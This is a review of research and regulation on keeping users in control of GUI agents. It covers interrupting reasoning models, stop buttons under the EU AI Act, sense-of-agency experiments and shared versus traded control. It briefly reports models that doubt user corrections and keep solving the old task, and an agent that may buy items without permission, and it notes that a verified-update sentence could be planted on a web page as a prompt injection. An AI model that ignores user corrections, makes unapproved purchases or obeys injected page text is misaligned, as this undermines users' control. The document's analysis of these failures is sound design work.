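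An agent can acknowledge a change to its task but fail to update what it has already entered, and this failure would be just as likely after a takeover. In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, a local attraction. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route. In the correct run, it changed the field and recalculated the route. An agent that resumes a task should therefore check every field that depends on the change, including those it filled in earlier.

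Zou and colleagues also report that Opus handles late interruptions better than early ones, while weaker models show the opposite pattern. The supporting table has identical rows for different models, so designers shouldn't rely on this finding.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer or act. A message that arrives during this reasoning can cause trouble of its own. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models at several points between 10% and 90% of the way through their reasoning on maths and programming problems. Their main results are for Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, three fairly small models from 2025 that anyone can download. They found three types of failure:

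- **Reasoning leakage.** When the researchers cut off the reasoning and demanded an answer, models often carried on reasoning inside the answer. On hard problems, this made answers up to ten times longer. In programming tasks, the reasoning continued in the comments of the code.
- **Panic.** When told to hurry, models sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. Accuracy on harder problems fell by up to 30%. Qwen and GPT-OSS were prone to this.
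- **Self-doubt.** When the researchers corrected a detail of the problem, models often questioned the correction and went on solving the old version. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. GPT-OSS showed little of this behaviour.

Self-doubt matters most when the user hands control back to the agent. An agent that has reasoned at length about 13 to 15 May could treat the user's new dates as an error. Wu and colleagues added a short statement, in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This fully solved the problem on the two easier sets of maths questions, but only partly on competition maths and programming.

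This remedy is risky for an agent that reads web pages, because an attacker could put the same sentence on a page as a prompt injection. The program running the agent should therefore mark genuine updates in a way that a web page can't imitate.

Restarting from scratch is rarely necessary, because with the added statement, models usually needed less reasoning to incorporate a correction than to start over. On the programming problems, GPT-OSS never used more than 110% of its original reasoning, even when the update came late.

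These results may not carry over directly to GUI agents, because the models solved one problem at a time and had no screen to operate. An agent's program can also avoid interrupting the model's reasoning. It can hold a message until the model finishes its current round, discard the action the model proposes, and start a new round with the message and a fresh screenshot. This adds a few seconds, which is acceptable because the program has already blocked the agent's input.

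### Testing a real takeover

Both studies changed what the model was told, but neither had a user take the pointer, change the page and hand control back, possibly without explanation. Resuming after that kind of takeover is harder in one way, because the agent has to discover the changes itself, and easier in another, because the user has already done part of the work.

Researchers could adapt InterruptBench to test whether an agent resumes correctly after a takeover. At 60% of the run, a script standing in for the user would take over the browser, correct the booking dates, change a phone number on another page and return control. The agent would then receive a log of these steps in some runs, a sentence from the user in others and only a new screenshot in the rest. The test would count how often the agent completed the booking, overwrote the user's changes or repeated a finished step.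 It should also include a run that InterruptBench lacks, in which the agent has the complete request from the start.

CowCorpus already contains recordings of real takeovers, so someone could also check whether the agent acted correctly after each handback. The tests would have to use current models, which complete far more tasks than the models in either study.

### Requiring a stop button by law

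A company can remove or weaken a takeover button whenever it likes. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* therefore proposes that regulators set rules for the interface itself. A control works only if the underlying system supports it, so a rule about the button would also force changes to that system. Precedents include laws in several countries that require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails.

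The proposal comes from an analysis of 22 agent systems, which produced six features that regulators could require. One is a way to transfer control, which covers both interruption and takeover. The others are visible plans and actions, supervision on sensitive sites, rules users can set, a memory users can edit, and a display of whether the agent's sandbox is intact.

Companies already have good reason to offer takeover because it makes their products easier to use. The argument for regulating it anyway is that they might drop it for convenience, under market pressure or after an A/B test (a trial of two versions on different users). But the proposal advises regulators to start with features that companies have little incentive to build, such as the sandbox display, so takeover wouldn't come first.

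If a rule requires only a takeover button, companies could comply with one that works badly. The proposal would have national AI safety institutes and other evaluators check that required controls behave as expected, but it doesn't define what they should measure. For takeover, a rule could require that no input from the agent reaches the device once the user has control, and that the agent asks before reversing the user's changes after handback.

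The European Union has a law on stop functions, but it doesn't apply yet. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state.

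High-risk systems fall into two groups with different deadlines. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The new dates, as given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are:

- **2 December 2027** (originally 2 August 2026) for systems used in listed fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
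- **2 August 2028** (originally 2 August 2027) for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

An agent that books hotels or orders groceries for its owner belongs to neither group, so Article 14 won't require it to have a stop button. An agent that screens job applicants by clicking through a recruitment site probably will need one. But the article sets no time limit for halting, has no rule on how the system should resume after a person has stepped in, and doesn't define a safe state for a half-finished task. If the agent has rejected 40 of 100 applicants when someone presses "stop", the provider has to decide whether those 40 rejections stand.

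## Do people feel in control of what an agent does for them?

A takeover that works gives the user effective control, but the user may not feel the agent's work is their own. Someone unpacking an order can think "I bought this" or "Gemini bought this", and the difference matters most when the order is wrong.

Psychologists use "sense of agency" to mean the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, outside events. *Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026) distinguishes this experience from the facts about who did what. Researchers who study interfaces often blur the two. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction (HCI). Some used "agency" to mean the experience of causing something, others used it to mean actual influence over it, and few gave a specific definition.

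### Feeling and judgement

The sense of agency has two parts. The feeling of agency is immediate and mostly goes unnoticed. Someone who presses a light switch knows without thinking that they turned on the lamp, and tends to notice the feeling only when the lamp stays dark. The judgement of agency comes afterwards, when people think back and decide who caused what happened. A user makes this kind of judgement when they look at a full shopping cart and remember asking for the eggs.

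Researchers measure the judgement by asking people to rate how much they caused something. They can't measure the feeling this way, because the question makes people reflect. Instead they use intentional binding, which is people's tendency to judge a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

Suppose someone hears a beep 400 milliseconds after a key goes down (the numbers are made up):

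| What happens | Actual interval | Average estimate | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person presses the key | 400 ms | 340 ms | −60 ms |
| A machine pushes the person's finger onto the key | 400 ms | 410 ms | +10 ms |

The binding here is 70 ms, the difference between the two errors. Researchers need the second row because some people underestimate all short intervals, no matter who caused them.

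In the original 2002 experiment, a voluntary key press and the tone that followed it seemed closer together in time to participants. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger move instead, the two seemed further apart, according to *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*.

People in that experiment watched a small clock whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds and reported where it pointed when they pressed the key or heard the tone. This method shows whether the press seems later or the tone earlier, but people can't watch a clock while using an app. Most studies of computer tasks therefore ask people to estimate the interval between an action and its effect instead, which is less robust.

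### When a computer helps

Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, tested how much help people can receive before they feel less in control. Their 24 participants moved a mouse pointer to whichever of two targets they liked and heard a beep shortly after hitting it. Software pulled the pointer towards the nearest target with varying strength.

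| Help | Average error in the estimate |
| --- | --- |
| None | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | +9.9 ms |
| High (the pointer keeps moving even if the hand stops) | +4.5 ms |

The estimates changed clearly only between mild and medium help (p < 0.01, so chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a hundred experiments). Coyle and colleagues suggest that a computer can help up to a tipping point without weakening the feeling of control. Judging by their comments, participants noticed even the mild help, so knowing about the help doesn't seem to be enough to remove the feeling. But the overall difference between the four levels was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the tipping point would probably be different for another kind of help.

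Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, divided a task between person and machine in a way that is closer to how agents work. Thirteen people without flying expertise supervised a simulated aircraft and changed its heading when another plane was in the way. The system always spotted the other plane, but the rest of the work varied:

| Level | Chooses the new heading | Enters it | Presses the button to carry it out |
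| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | System | System | Person |
| 4 | System | System | System |

Participants estimated the time from the button press (or, at level 4, from a green light) to a message showing whether the manoeuvre had worked. They also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each step towards automation, the estimates got longer and the ratings fell (p < 0.01 for every step). The estimates differed clearly between levels at delays of 1.5 and 2.25 seconds, but not at 0.75 seconds.

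The correlation between each person's estimates and ratings across the four automation levels averaged −0.84. Berberian and colleagues take this as support for intentional binding as a measure of agency. The support is weaker than it looks, because any two things that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly over four levels.

Level 3 resembles an agent that prepares a whole order and leaves the user only to press "Confirm". Participants pressed the same button as at level 1, but they rated themselves as less of a cause, and their estimates also suggest a weaker feeling of control. A confirmation button therefore doesn't make up for the choices the user no longer makes.

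### When people give orders to each other

An agent's user is more like a boss than a pilot. In *Action and perception in social contexts*, Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) had people work in pairs. The leader pressed a key, which caused a tone, and the follower had to press another key as soon as the tone sounded. Both estimated the time from the leader's key press to the tone and from the tone to the follower's key press. In a first experiment with 28 people, leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for both intervals. The shorter estimates suggest that leaders felt some agency over what the follower did.

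In a second experiment, with data from 23 people, the follower's key press caused a tone of its own. The leaders again gave shorter estimates for the first two intervals, but not for the time between the follower's key press and the second tone (p = 0.31). They seemed to feel agency over the follower's action but not over its result.

Pfister and colleagues are careful about this last finding. The second tone came later and followed several other events, and either the delay or those events could have weakened the binding. The study also compared leaders with followers, so the finding shows only that the two groups didn't clearly differ.

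*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered someone to act than when they acted themselves, and those who obeyed had a weaker sense of agency than when they chose freely. With a software agent, the user is the only person involved, so perhaps nobody feels that they caused the result.

### When people give orders to a computer

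Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, replaced the follower with a computer. They ran two experiments online. In the first, each trial went like this:

1. The participant gives a command. A general command is a press of the space bar, after which the computer picks a direction at random. A specific command is a press of an arrow key, which sets the direction.
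2. A beep sounds 200 to 700 ms later.
3. After another 300 to 700 ms, a synthetic voice speaks the direction, such as "left". This is the computer's own action.
4. After a further 200 to 700 ms, a square on the screen moves that way. This is the final outcome.
5. The participant estimates one of the three intervals, which they knew in advance.

Thirty-six people took part, 26 of them in India, and each completed 120 trials. Didion and colleagues left out one person who gave very low estimates throughout.

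The second experiment had 50 participants, and the analysis included 47 of them. It turned the task into a game in which a ghost moved left or right and won or lost ten points. There was no beep, so the voice responded directly to the key press. After every 18 trials, participants also rated how much they had caused the ghost's last movement, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement").

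The table compares people's estimates with what the actual length of the interval would predict. A shorter estimate counts as a sign of agency.

| Interval | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key press to beep | Shorter (V = 96, p < 0.001) | (no beep) |
| Beep or key press to spoken command | No clear difference (t = −0.98, p = 0.33) | 42 ms shorter (t = −2.86, p = 0.006) |
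| Spoken command to movement | Longer (t = 2.97, p = 0.005) | 31 ms longer, not significant (t = 1.93, p = 0.059) |

Estimates differed clearly between the intervals in both experiments (F = 28.28 and F = 74.55, both p < 0.001). They did not differ significantly between specific and general commands (p = 0.87 and p = 0.32).

The ratings showed a different pattern. After a specific command, people mostly judged that they had caused the movement. After a general command, they mostly judged that they hadn't, whether they had won or lost points.

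Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome, though people do judge that they caused the outcome when it is meaningful and their command is specific. The conclusion about the first action rests on the second experiment, because the first experiment found no clear feeling of agency over the spoken command. The beep that came in between may explain the difference.

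### How far these results reach

The evidence on how people judge their control is about the effect of specific commands, not meaningful outcomes. Only the second experiment asked for ratings, and every trial in it involved points, so we don't know how people would have rated a movement with no points at stake. The ratings were also quite accurate, because people gave themselves little credit for the direction after a general command, when the computer had chosen it.

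The experiments didn't test what happens when a specific command turns out badly, which is the case that matters when an agent orders the wrong eggs. Participants who could choose chose the points in 99% of trials, and Didion and colleagues excluded the few exceptions. People might well blame the computer for a bad result after taking the credit for a good one.

Longer intervals produce larger errors, so Didion and colleagues calculated how much of each error came from the interval's length and analysed only the remainder. The remainder averages about zero across all the intervals, so if one interval comes out shorter than predicted, another has to come out longer. The results therefore show that any feeling of agency was weaker for the movement than for the spoken command, but not that it was absent. The uncorrected errors in the first experiment showed a similar pattern. The researchers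 also didn't include a comparison in which the computer acted without a command.

The computer in these experiments spoke one word, never misunderstood, and finished within about two seconds. A modern agent may spend 20 minutes on a grocery order and make dozens of choices that the user never mentioned. Didion and colleagues acknowledge that their task was simple and that the results may not carry over to personal agents.

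Researchers could test this by having people give a real agent specific and general requests, and secretly make some orders go wrong. They would then ask the participants who caused the result and who should pay for it.

### What intentional binding measures

Psychologists also disagree about whether intentional binding measures agency. Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, found that mechanical causes produce it too, and concluded that it comes from seeing one event cause another, whether or not the cause is intentional.

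Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, reached a similar conclusion using virtual reality. People either pressed a button themselves, watched a virtual hand press it or saw it go down by itself. The binding was just as strong when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button.

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated this test three times with 26 people each and got the opposite result. Estimates were 64, 36 and 32 ms shorter when people pressed the button themselves than when they watched the hand. They conclude that intention matters. They suspect that the original test's less precise hand tracking explains the different results, but they couldn't establish this.

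Their participants also moved their own hand only when they pressed the button, so the movement may have made the difference instead of the intention. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*. In their first experiment, 43 people estimated the length of an interval that began in one of three ways: they pressed a key, the experimenter pushed their finger down, or a tone sounded. A signal on the screen made all three about equally predictable. Estimates were no shorter when people pressed the key themselves than when the experimenter moved their finger. Both were shorter than when a tone began the interval.

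Two earlier findings fit this explanation. In another experiment by Coyle and colleagues, binding was 109 ms when people tapped their own arm and 43 ms when they pressed a button, perhaps because a tap on the arm gives more sensation. *Empirical evidence for a diminished sense of agency in speech interfaces* (Limerick, Moore and Coyle, 2015) reports weaker binding with voice commands than with a keyboard. That could mean people feel less in control when they speak to an agent, or only that speaking involves no key press.

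Researchers still disagree about whether temporal binding measures the sense of agency. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), which pools many earlier studies, describes it as a reliable measure. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) argue that it mainly reflects how predictable an action's effects are. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026) reports no binding. In *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024), binding didn't correlate significantly with people's self-reported sense of agency (p = 0.41).

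If Kong and colleagues are right, the time estimates in the Didion experiments may have little to do with agency. The interval that seemed shorter began with the participant's own key press, and the one that seemed longer began with a voice. Kong and colleagues also found that intervals seemed shorter when they began with a movement than when they began with a tone, even if the participant hadn't chosen to move.

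The aircraft study is harder to explain this way. People entered the heading and pressed the button themselves at both level 1 and level 2, but their estimates were longer at level 2, where the system chose the heading. That may be because people at level 1 had just worked out a heading and so paid less attention to the time.

Designers shouldn't rely on intentional binding alone to test whether people feel in control of an agent. Ratings also have weaknesses, but they can cover a whole errand, and designers can ask about particular choices, such as who picked the milk.

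### Prompting people to reflect

Didion and colleagues argue that designers can't rely on instinct if they want people to feel in control and take responsibility for what a computer does on their orders. They recommend systems that encourage people to reflect on their part in the outcome, and suggest adding "friction", meaning small, deliberate obstacles that make people stop and think.

This advice doesn't depend much on the dispute about binding. Reflection could make up for the lack of an immediate feeling of agency, and a moment's thought before a payment is useful even if people don't lack that feeling. But neither experiment tested friction. The ratings rose when people had made the choice themselves, which suggests that letting users make the choices they care about would be a more direct approach. Choosing between two brands of eggs should strengthen the sense of agency more than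 answering "Have you checked this order?" Friction may also become less effective if it comes too often, as Gomes and McPeak argue that permission requests do.

A good time for one such pause is just before payment. The interface could list the user's choices and the agent's separately, for example "You asked for: 12 eggs, oat milk. Gemini chose: the brand of eggs, soy milk instead of oat." The user could then accept or change specific choices.

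The wording of an agent's messages needs care because it can change people's judgement without giving them any more control. Didion and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people shared a task with a computer. Measurements of binding showed no sign that people felt agency, but they judged that they had caused the outcome when the researchers told them so. A message such as "You chose soy milk" could lead users to accept the blame for the agent's decision.

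### Google's notice to users

Google tells users that they are responsible for what its agent does. In February 2026, Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps on your Android* reported a notice for first-time users, found in a test version of Google's app: "You’re responsible for what it does on your behalf, so supervise it closely." The article called this advice seemingly counterproductive for a feature designed to need little supervision. Text in a test version can change before release, but Google's current help page has the same rule, even for unexpected purchases.

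By contrast, Google's marketing in *Task Assistance with Gemini* promises that users can save mental energy "while remaining in complete control of every action". Users can control every action only if they supervise closely, and then they don't save much mental energy.

The notice makes users responsible, but it probably does little to make them feel that way. It appears before the first task, when there is no order to think about. It also covers all requests in the same way, including one of Google's examples, "Order groceries to my mom's house", which leaves nearly every choice to Gemini. If the Didion results carry over, users will readily accept responsibility for an address they typed, but will be much less willing to accept it for a brand that Gemini picked.

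Google can reply that users choose to delegate, can stop Gemini at any time and normally place the order themselves. That is a fair answer for anything visible in the cart when the user places the order. It is much weaker when Gemini buys something without permission, which Google lists as a possible mistake, because the user didn't choose that purchase and may have had no chance to stop it.

In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) warned designers to balance computer assistance against users' sense of agency, particularly when a human supervisor is held responsible for failures. Google could repeat Gemini's notice at payment and include details of the order, for example, "You are about to pay $58 for 14 items. Gemini chose five of them." It could also take responsibility for purchases that the user never approved.

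## How the manner of sharing control changes the experience

How much people feel in control also depends on how they and the machine divide the work from moment to moment. In shared control, both act on the same thing at the same time, as when a driver holds the wheel while a lane-keeping system gently turns it. In traded control, one takes over from the other, so either the driver or the car is steering.

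GUI agents mostly use traded control, as with Gemini's "Take control" button. Shared control is hard to arrange on a screen because a click on "Buy" and a click on "Cancel" can't be combined into something in between, as two forces on a steering wheel can. A user and an agent can still share control at a higher level, for example if the user edits the shopping list while the agent fills the cart from it.

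### Why most of the evidence comes from cars and robots

Cars that steer and keep their speed by themselves have been on sale for years, and most require the driver to watch the road and step in when something goes wrong. The driver stays legally responsible, much as Google holds users responsible for what Gemini does. A late takeover can kill someone, so researchers have studied takeovers closely. They can also measure takeovers precisely, because a sensor in the steering wheel records when and how hard the driver turns it.

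Taking over from an agent on a phone or laptop is usually less urgent and less dangerous than taking over from a car. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres every second, so one of the two experiments in *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) was about the time budget, which is how long a driver has to respond after the car requests a takeover. An agent that needs a password can wait until the evening. A bad takeover of an agent may result in an order for the wrong eggs, but it won't cause a crash.

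A car also needs constant steering, so someone has to take the wheel the moment it's released, and the car can't just stop in the middle of overtaking. An agent works in separate clicks and keystrokes, so it can stop between them, and usually nothing gets worse while the user reads the screen.

In other ways the user's job is harder than the driver's. A driver can see the road, but a user who takes over in a background window first has to work out what the agent has done there. Findings about how many seconds drivers need are therefore of little use to designers of agents, though those about what makes a takeover unpleasant are more likely to apply.

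### Steering together or taking turns

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements in a driving simulator. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and from Delft University of Technology, wore virtual reality headsets and drove along a two-lane country road. The car kept to 50 km/h, so they only had to steer. They repeatedly had to move into the oncoming lane to overtake slower traffic.

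The car's steering system followed a fixed path. At one point in every automated run, that path led into a motorcycle without any warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. Each person drove four runs with each arrangement, in random order:

- With haptic shared control ("haptic" means working through touch), the driver and the system turned the wheel together, and the driver felt the system's pull throughout.
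- With traded control, the system let go as soon as the driver turned the wheel with more than a very light force. Once the driver had eased off for more than a second, it gradually took over again.

The table shows how drivers behaved.

| Measure | Shared control, compared with traded control |
| --- | --- |
| Reaction time when the car headed for the motorcycle | Shorter (p < 0.001) |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer, and so safer (p = 0.03) |
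| Greatest force on the wheel | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Number of takeovers | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Opposing forces, steering reversals, smoothness, distance from the system's path | No clear difference |

The first and fourth results are weaker than they look, because George and colleagues measured the two arrangements differently. Under shared control, they counted a driver as reacting or taking over when the driver pushed against the system, and under traded control, when the system gave up its authority. The time to collision doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on where the vehicles are. It was better under shared control by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest difference.

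After each run, participants rated from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control over the car. These ratings were higher with shared control, as were those for safety, trust and working together. But these comparisons were exploratory. The researchers had made no predictions about them, and they ran many tests without correcting for the risk that some would come out positive by chance. Participants felt about equally responsible under both arrangements.

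In written comments, drivers said they felt more in control when they could override the system easily and always had access to the wheel. Four complained about the effort of readjusting after abrupt takeovers, and one about having to stay constantly alert. The traded version had no sound to announce a change of control, and adding one might have made the changes feel less abrupt. Under shared control, drivers disliked it when the system pulled against them, and one felt less responsible because the system had forced them into certain moves.

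The ratings don't show how much control drivers had. Drivers tended to rate their control higher in runs where they reacted more slowly to the motorcycle (p = 0.01), although a late reaction leaves less room to prevent a crash. They also felt the car understood them better when they and the system pulled against each other less, even though the system couldn't adapt to anyone. A GUI agent that rarely gets in the user's way could similarly earn high ratings, so a test of its takeover button should also measure how quickly the user can stop it.

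Taking over from an agent can be less abrupt than taking over from a self-driving car, because the agent can pause. After the user takes over, the interface could leave the screen unchanged and show a line such as "I was about to choose the delivery time." The user could then read for as long as they liked before doing anything.

### When sharing is no better than switching

*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) found no advantage for shared control of telepresence robots, which carry a camera so that someone far away can look around. In two experiments, each with a final sample of 20, people guided a simulated robot through a forest while their control was subject to a one-second delay. They had to keep it away from pools of toxic waste whose positions the robot had no information about.

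In the switching version, the robot drove itself unless the user pressed a button to drive by hand. In the shared version, the robot always drove. The user moved a joystick to show how far to the left or right they wanted it to go, and the route planner then favored that strip of ground. The robot usually took a new path through it but still avoided obstacles it could detect.

Kalliokoski and colleagues expected the shared version to be less work. They found no significant difference in workload or preference in either experiment, even when users in the second also had to look out for animals. With samples of 20, they could have missed a modest difference, but probably not a large one.

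An earlier version of the shared control annoyed people because the robot returned to its own route as soon as they stopped steering. Users described this as "fighting against the robot". A GUI agent would probably annoy users in the same way if it put soy milk back in the cart after they had taken it out. In the new version, the user's input changes the robot's plan as well as its next movement. Likewise, when the user removes an item from the cart, a GUI agent should also cross the item off its list.

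*Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for sharing, in a two-handed task that used magnetism to move tiny objects. One system smoothly adjusted its share of the work to the situation. People rated the workload of using it 35.9% lower than with a system that changed its share in sudden steps, and 44.4% lower than with one whose share never changed. The benefit probably came from adjusting to the situation, although the paper credits the absence of abrupt transitions. The system with a fixed share had no abrupt transitions either, yet the two percentages imply that its workload was about 15% higher than that of the system with sudden steps.

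Together, these experiments give designers of GUI agents little reason to replace the takeover button with joint clicking. They better support making the change of control gentle and keeping what the user has done.

### Taking over by accident

Drivers also take over without meaning to. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who had owned a semi-autonomous car for at least six months, 12 of them a Tesla. One said that most of their takeovers were accidental, because they tap the brake by reflex when the car heads into a corner, and the system switches off. Another said that barely touching the pedal is enough.

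The steering wheel causes a similar problem. The car treats a light pull on the wheel as a sign that the driver is paying attention, and a slightly stronger pull as a takeover. The driver therefore has to pull hard enough to show attention but not hard enough to take over. The first driver rests an elbow on the armrest to keep the pressure steady. If the driver flinches and grabs the wheel, the reaction is "Oh, I didn't want it," because the car has handed over the steering.

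Others had the opposite problem, with the car returning control when they weren't ready. One said it "dumps me out of autopilot whenever things get slightly confusing". The driver with the elbow on the armrest called constant readiness exhausting. Only two of the 16 described accidental takeovers. Interviews can't show how common these are, but they do show how a habit can turn into an unintended command.

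Computer users also habitually nudge the mouse to wake the screen, scroll while they read, and rest a hand on the trackpad. An agent that yields to any keyboard or pointer input, as Codex does when it operates a locked Mac, would treat all of these as takeovers.

In a car, an accidental takeover is dangerous if the driver doesn't notice it, because nobody may be steering, whereas on a computer it stalls the task, perhaps for hours if the user has left the room. Missing a real attempt to stop the agent can be much worse, because the agent might go on to pay for the wrong order. An agent that shares the user's pointer should therefore pause at the lightest touch, but treat that touch only as a request to pause.

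What happens next should depend on what the user does:

- If the user clicks or types in the agent's window, this is a takeover. The agent waits for the user to press "Continue".
- If the pointer moves and nothing else happens, the interface shows a countdown of a few seconds, which the user can cancel. The agent then checks the screen and resumes.
- If the user types in another window while the agent works in the background with its own pointer and focus, the agent carries on.

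Before a payment or a deletion, the agent should wait for a clear answer instead of using a countdown. The simulator's rule of taking control back after a second would be wrong almost everywhere on a computer, because someone who has stopped moving the mouse may be reading the price. The interface should always show who has control, for example with a coloured frame, so that users notice an accidental pause. Nobody seems to have tested rules like these with users, and any countdown length is a guess.

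### Household robots

The driving and telepresence studies varied who steers. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) also varied who had programmed the machine. Its 21 participants were recruited at an American university and aged 18 to 34, and 18 were women. They watched a video of a household robot, read about four versions of it, and answered six questions, on a scale of 1 to 5, about how much control, choice and responsibility they would have with each version. The table gives the average ratings predicted by the study's statistical model.

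| Robot | Who determines its actions | Sense of agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully autonomous | The manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| Programmed by the user | What the user has demonstrated | 2.5 |
| Remote-controlled by a professional | A hired operator | 1.4 |
| Remote-controlled by the user | The user | 3.4 |

The model is

rating = 3.365 − 0.865A − 1.996T + 0.980AT

where A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and T is 1 if a third party programs or operates it (otherwise they are 0). For the fully autonomous robot, both are 1, which gives 1.484. If the user trusts the third party, the model adds 1.25, and the hired operator then scores about as high as the robot that the user has programmed.

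A third party's involvement lowers the sense-of-agency rating more than twice as much as the robot's autonomy does. According to the survey, people can keep much of their sense of agency over an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. Codex's Record & Replay applies this idea to a computer by having the user demonstrate a workflow, though the survey doesn't show whether this has the same effect.

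The last term in the formula suggests that autonomy makes hardly any difference once a third party is involved. This may only be because participants couldn't give a score below 1. Without that term, the fully autonomous robot would score 0.5.

The descriptions also differed in whether participants could take over. Participants read that they could use a controller to take over the robot they had programmed whenever they were dissatisfied with its behaviour. They read that the fully autonomous robot might start chores without a command, and that they could stop it only at its power switch. Some of the one-point gap between the two robots may therefore come from the ability to take over. That would support providing takeover buttons, but the survey can't separate this effect from the effect of programming.

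Participants also ranked the four robots for household tasks. The researchers dropped two of the eight tasks because they had confused people. In the other six, preferences changed with the risk:

| Tasks | What people preferred |
| --- | --- |
| Watering plants, fetching the mail | A robot that acts autonomously, whether programmed by the user or the manufacturer |
| Feeding the dog, playing a board game with an ill mother | Most often a robot they control themselves, with opinions divided on the second choice |
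| Making a snack for a child with allergies, fetching prescribed medicine | Overwhelmingly a robot they control themselves, with the fully autonomous one last |

The middle row shows that people considered more than risk. Some wanted a human to operate the robot because their mother would feel less lonely, and one compared a hired operator to a pet sitter. Over a third of participants raised security or trust concerns about the mail, such as a stranger seeing their packages.

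A GUI agent could follow the same pattern within a single order by choosing the milk on its own but letting the user select anything for the child with allergies. The survey is weak evidence for any particular setting, though, because none of the participants had used these robots. After steering one around the kitchen by remote control for ten minutes, someone might be happier to let it make the snack.

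### Less effort and less control

People who control every step also have to do more work. In *Who is in Control?*, Yang, Sasikumar and colleagues (2025) measured both control and workload with 24 participants who wore augmented-reality headsets, which display instructions over real objects. The participants learned to assemble two wooden puzzles, an easy one and then a hard one, and carried boxes between two tables, first empty and then heavy. The researchers randomly assigned each person to start with the puzzles or the boxes.

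Half the participants controlled the assistance. With the puzzles, they pressed a button to see the next step. With the boxes, they heard an encouraging message if they had said they were tired. For the other half, the next step appeared on a fixed schedule, and so did the messages. The differences were these:

- The automatic group reported less mental workload in three of the four tasks (p = 0.004 and 0.032 for the boxes, 0.021 for the hard puzzle).
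- The two groups performed about equally well. Seven of the 12 people with the button and five of the 12 without it solved the hard puzzle without hints.
- The automatic group's overall ratings of autonomy were lower in every task, but never significantly so.
- Ten of the 12 people in the automatic group said they would have liked to set the pace of the puzzle instructions.

According to the paper's abstract, less control reduced both workload and perceived autonomy in several tasks. The evidence on autonomy is weak. It consists of two results, each with p = 0.034, out of 20 comparisons (five questions asked after each of four tasks), and chance alone would produce about one such result.

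The workload result was clearest for the light boxes. This is puzzling because the two groups differed there only in when they heard a few words of encouragement, which is very little control to give up. With 12 people in each group, the automatic group may by chance have included more people who find such tasks easy.

The participants' wish to set the pace is more convincing because they had just gone without that control. But not everyone shared it. One participant used the waiting time to reflect, and another was happy to follow the system as a novice but would want control with more experience. A GUI agent could begin at a steady pace with a visible "Wait" button, and let users turn on step-by-step control when they want it.

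*Swarm UIs* (Jobert, Korghlou et al., 2026) studied interfaces made up of many small robots that help the user with a task. Across three experiments and nine levels of assistance, users felt less sense of agency as assistance increased. The effect was the same for easy and difficult tasks, so needing the help didn't preserve people's sense of agency. Making the robots more predictable changed the sense of agency only at the lowest levels of assistance. If this applies to GUI agents too, users will still have little sense of agency when an agent does nearly everything, even if it is reliable.

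The swarm experiments, the household survey and the aircraft study by Berberian and colleagues all found that people feel less in control as the machine does more. The evidence that people benefit from having less to do is less consistent, as the studies with boxes and telepresence robots show. But a user can avoid most of the clicking and still decide which eggs to buy, when to start and when to stop. Designers should first automate the steps that involve no choice, since those take effort without giving the user much say.

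### What researchers have tested with GUI agents

No published experiment seems to have compared shared with traded control of a live GUI agent, or a takeover button with an agent that yields to any touch. The closest is Yang and colleagues' study of TaskVM, in which people rated their control over recovery higher with TaskVM than with a chat. The researchers replayed recorded runs so that both interfaces had the same outcomes, which makes the ratings easier to compare but leaves out the experience of taking control from an agent that is still working.

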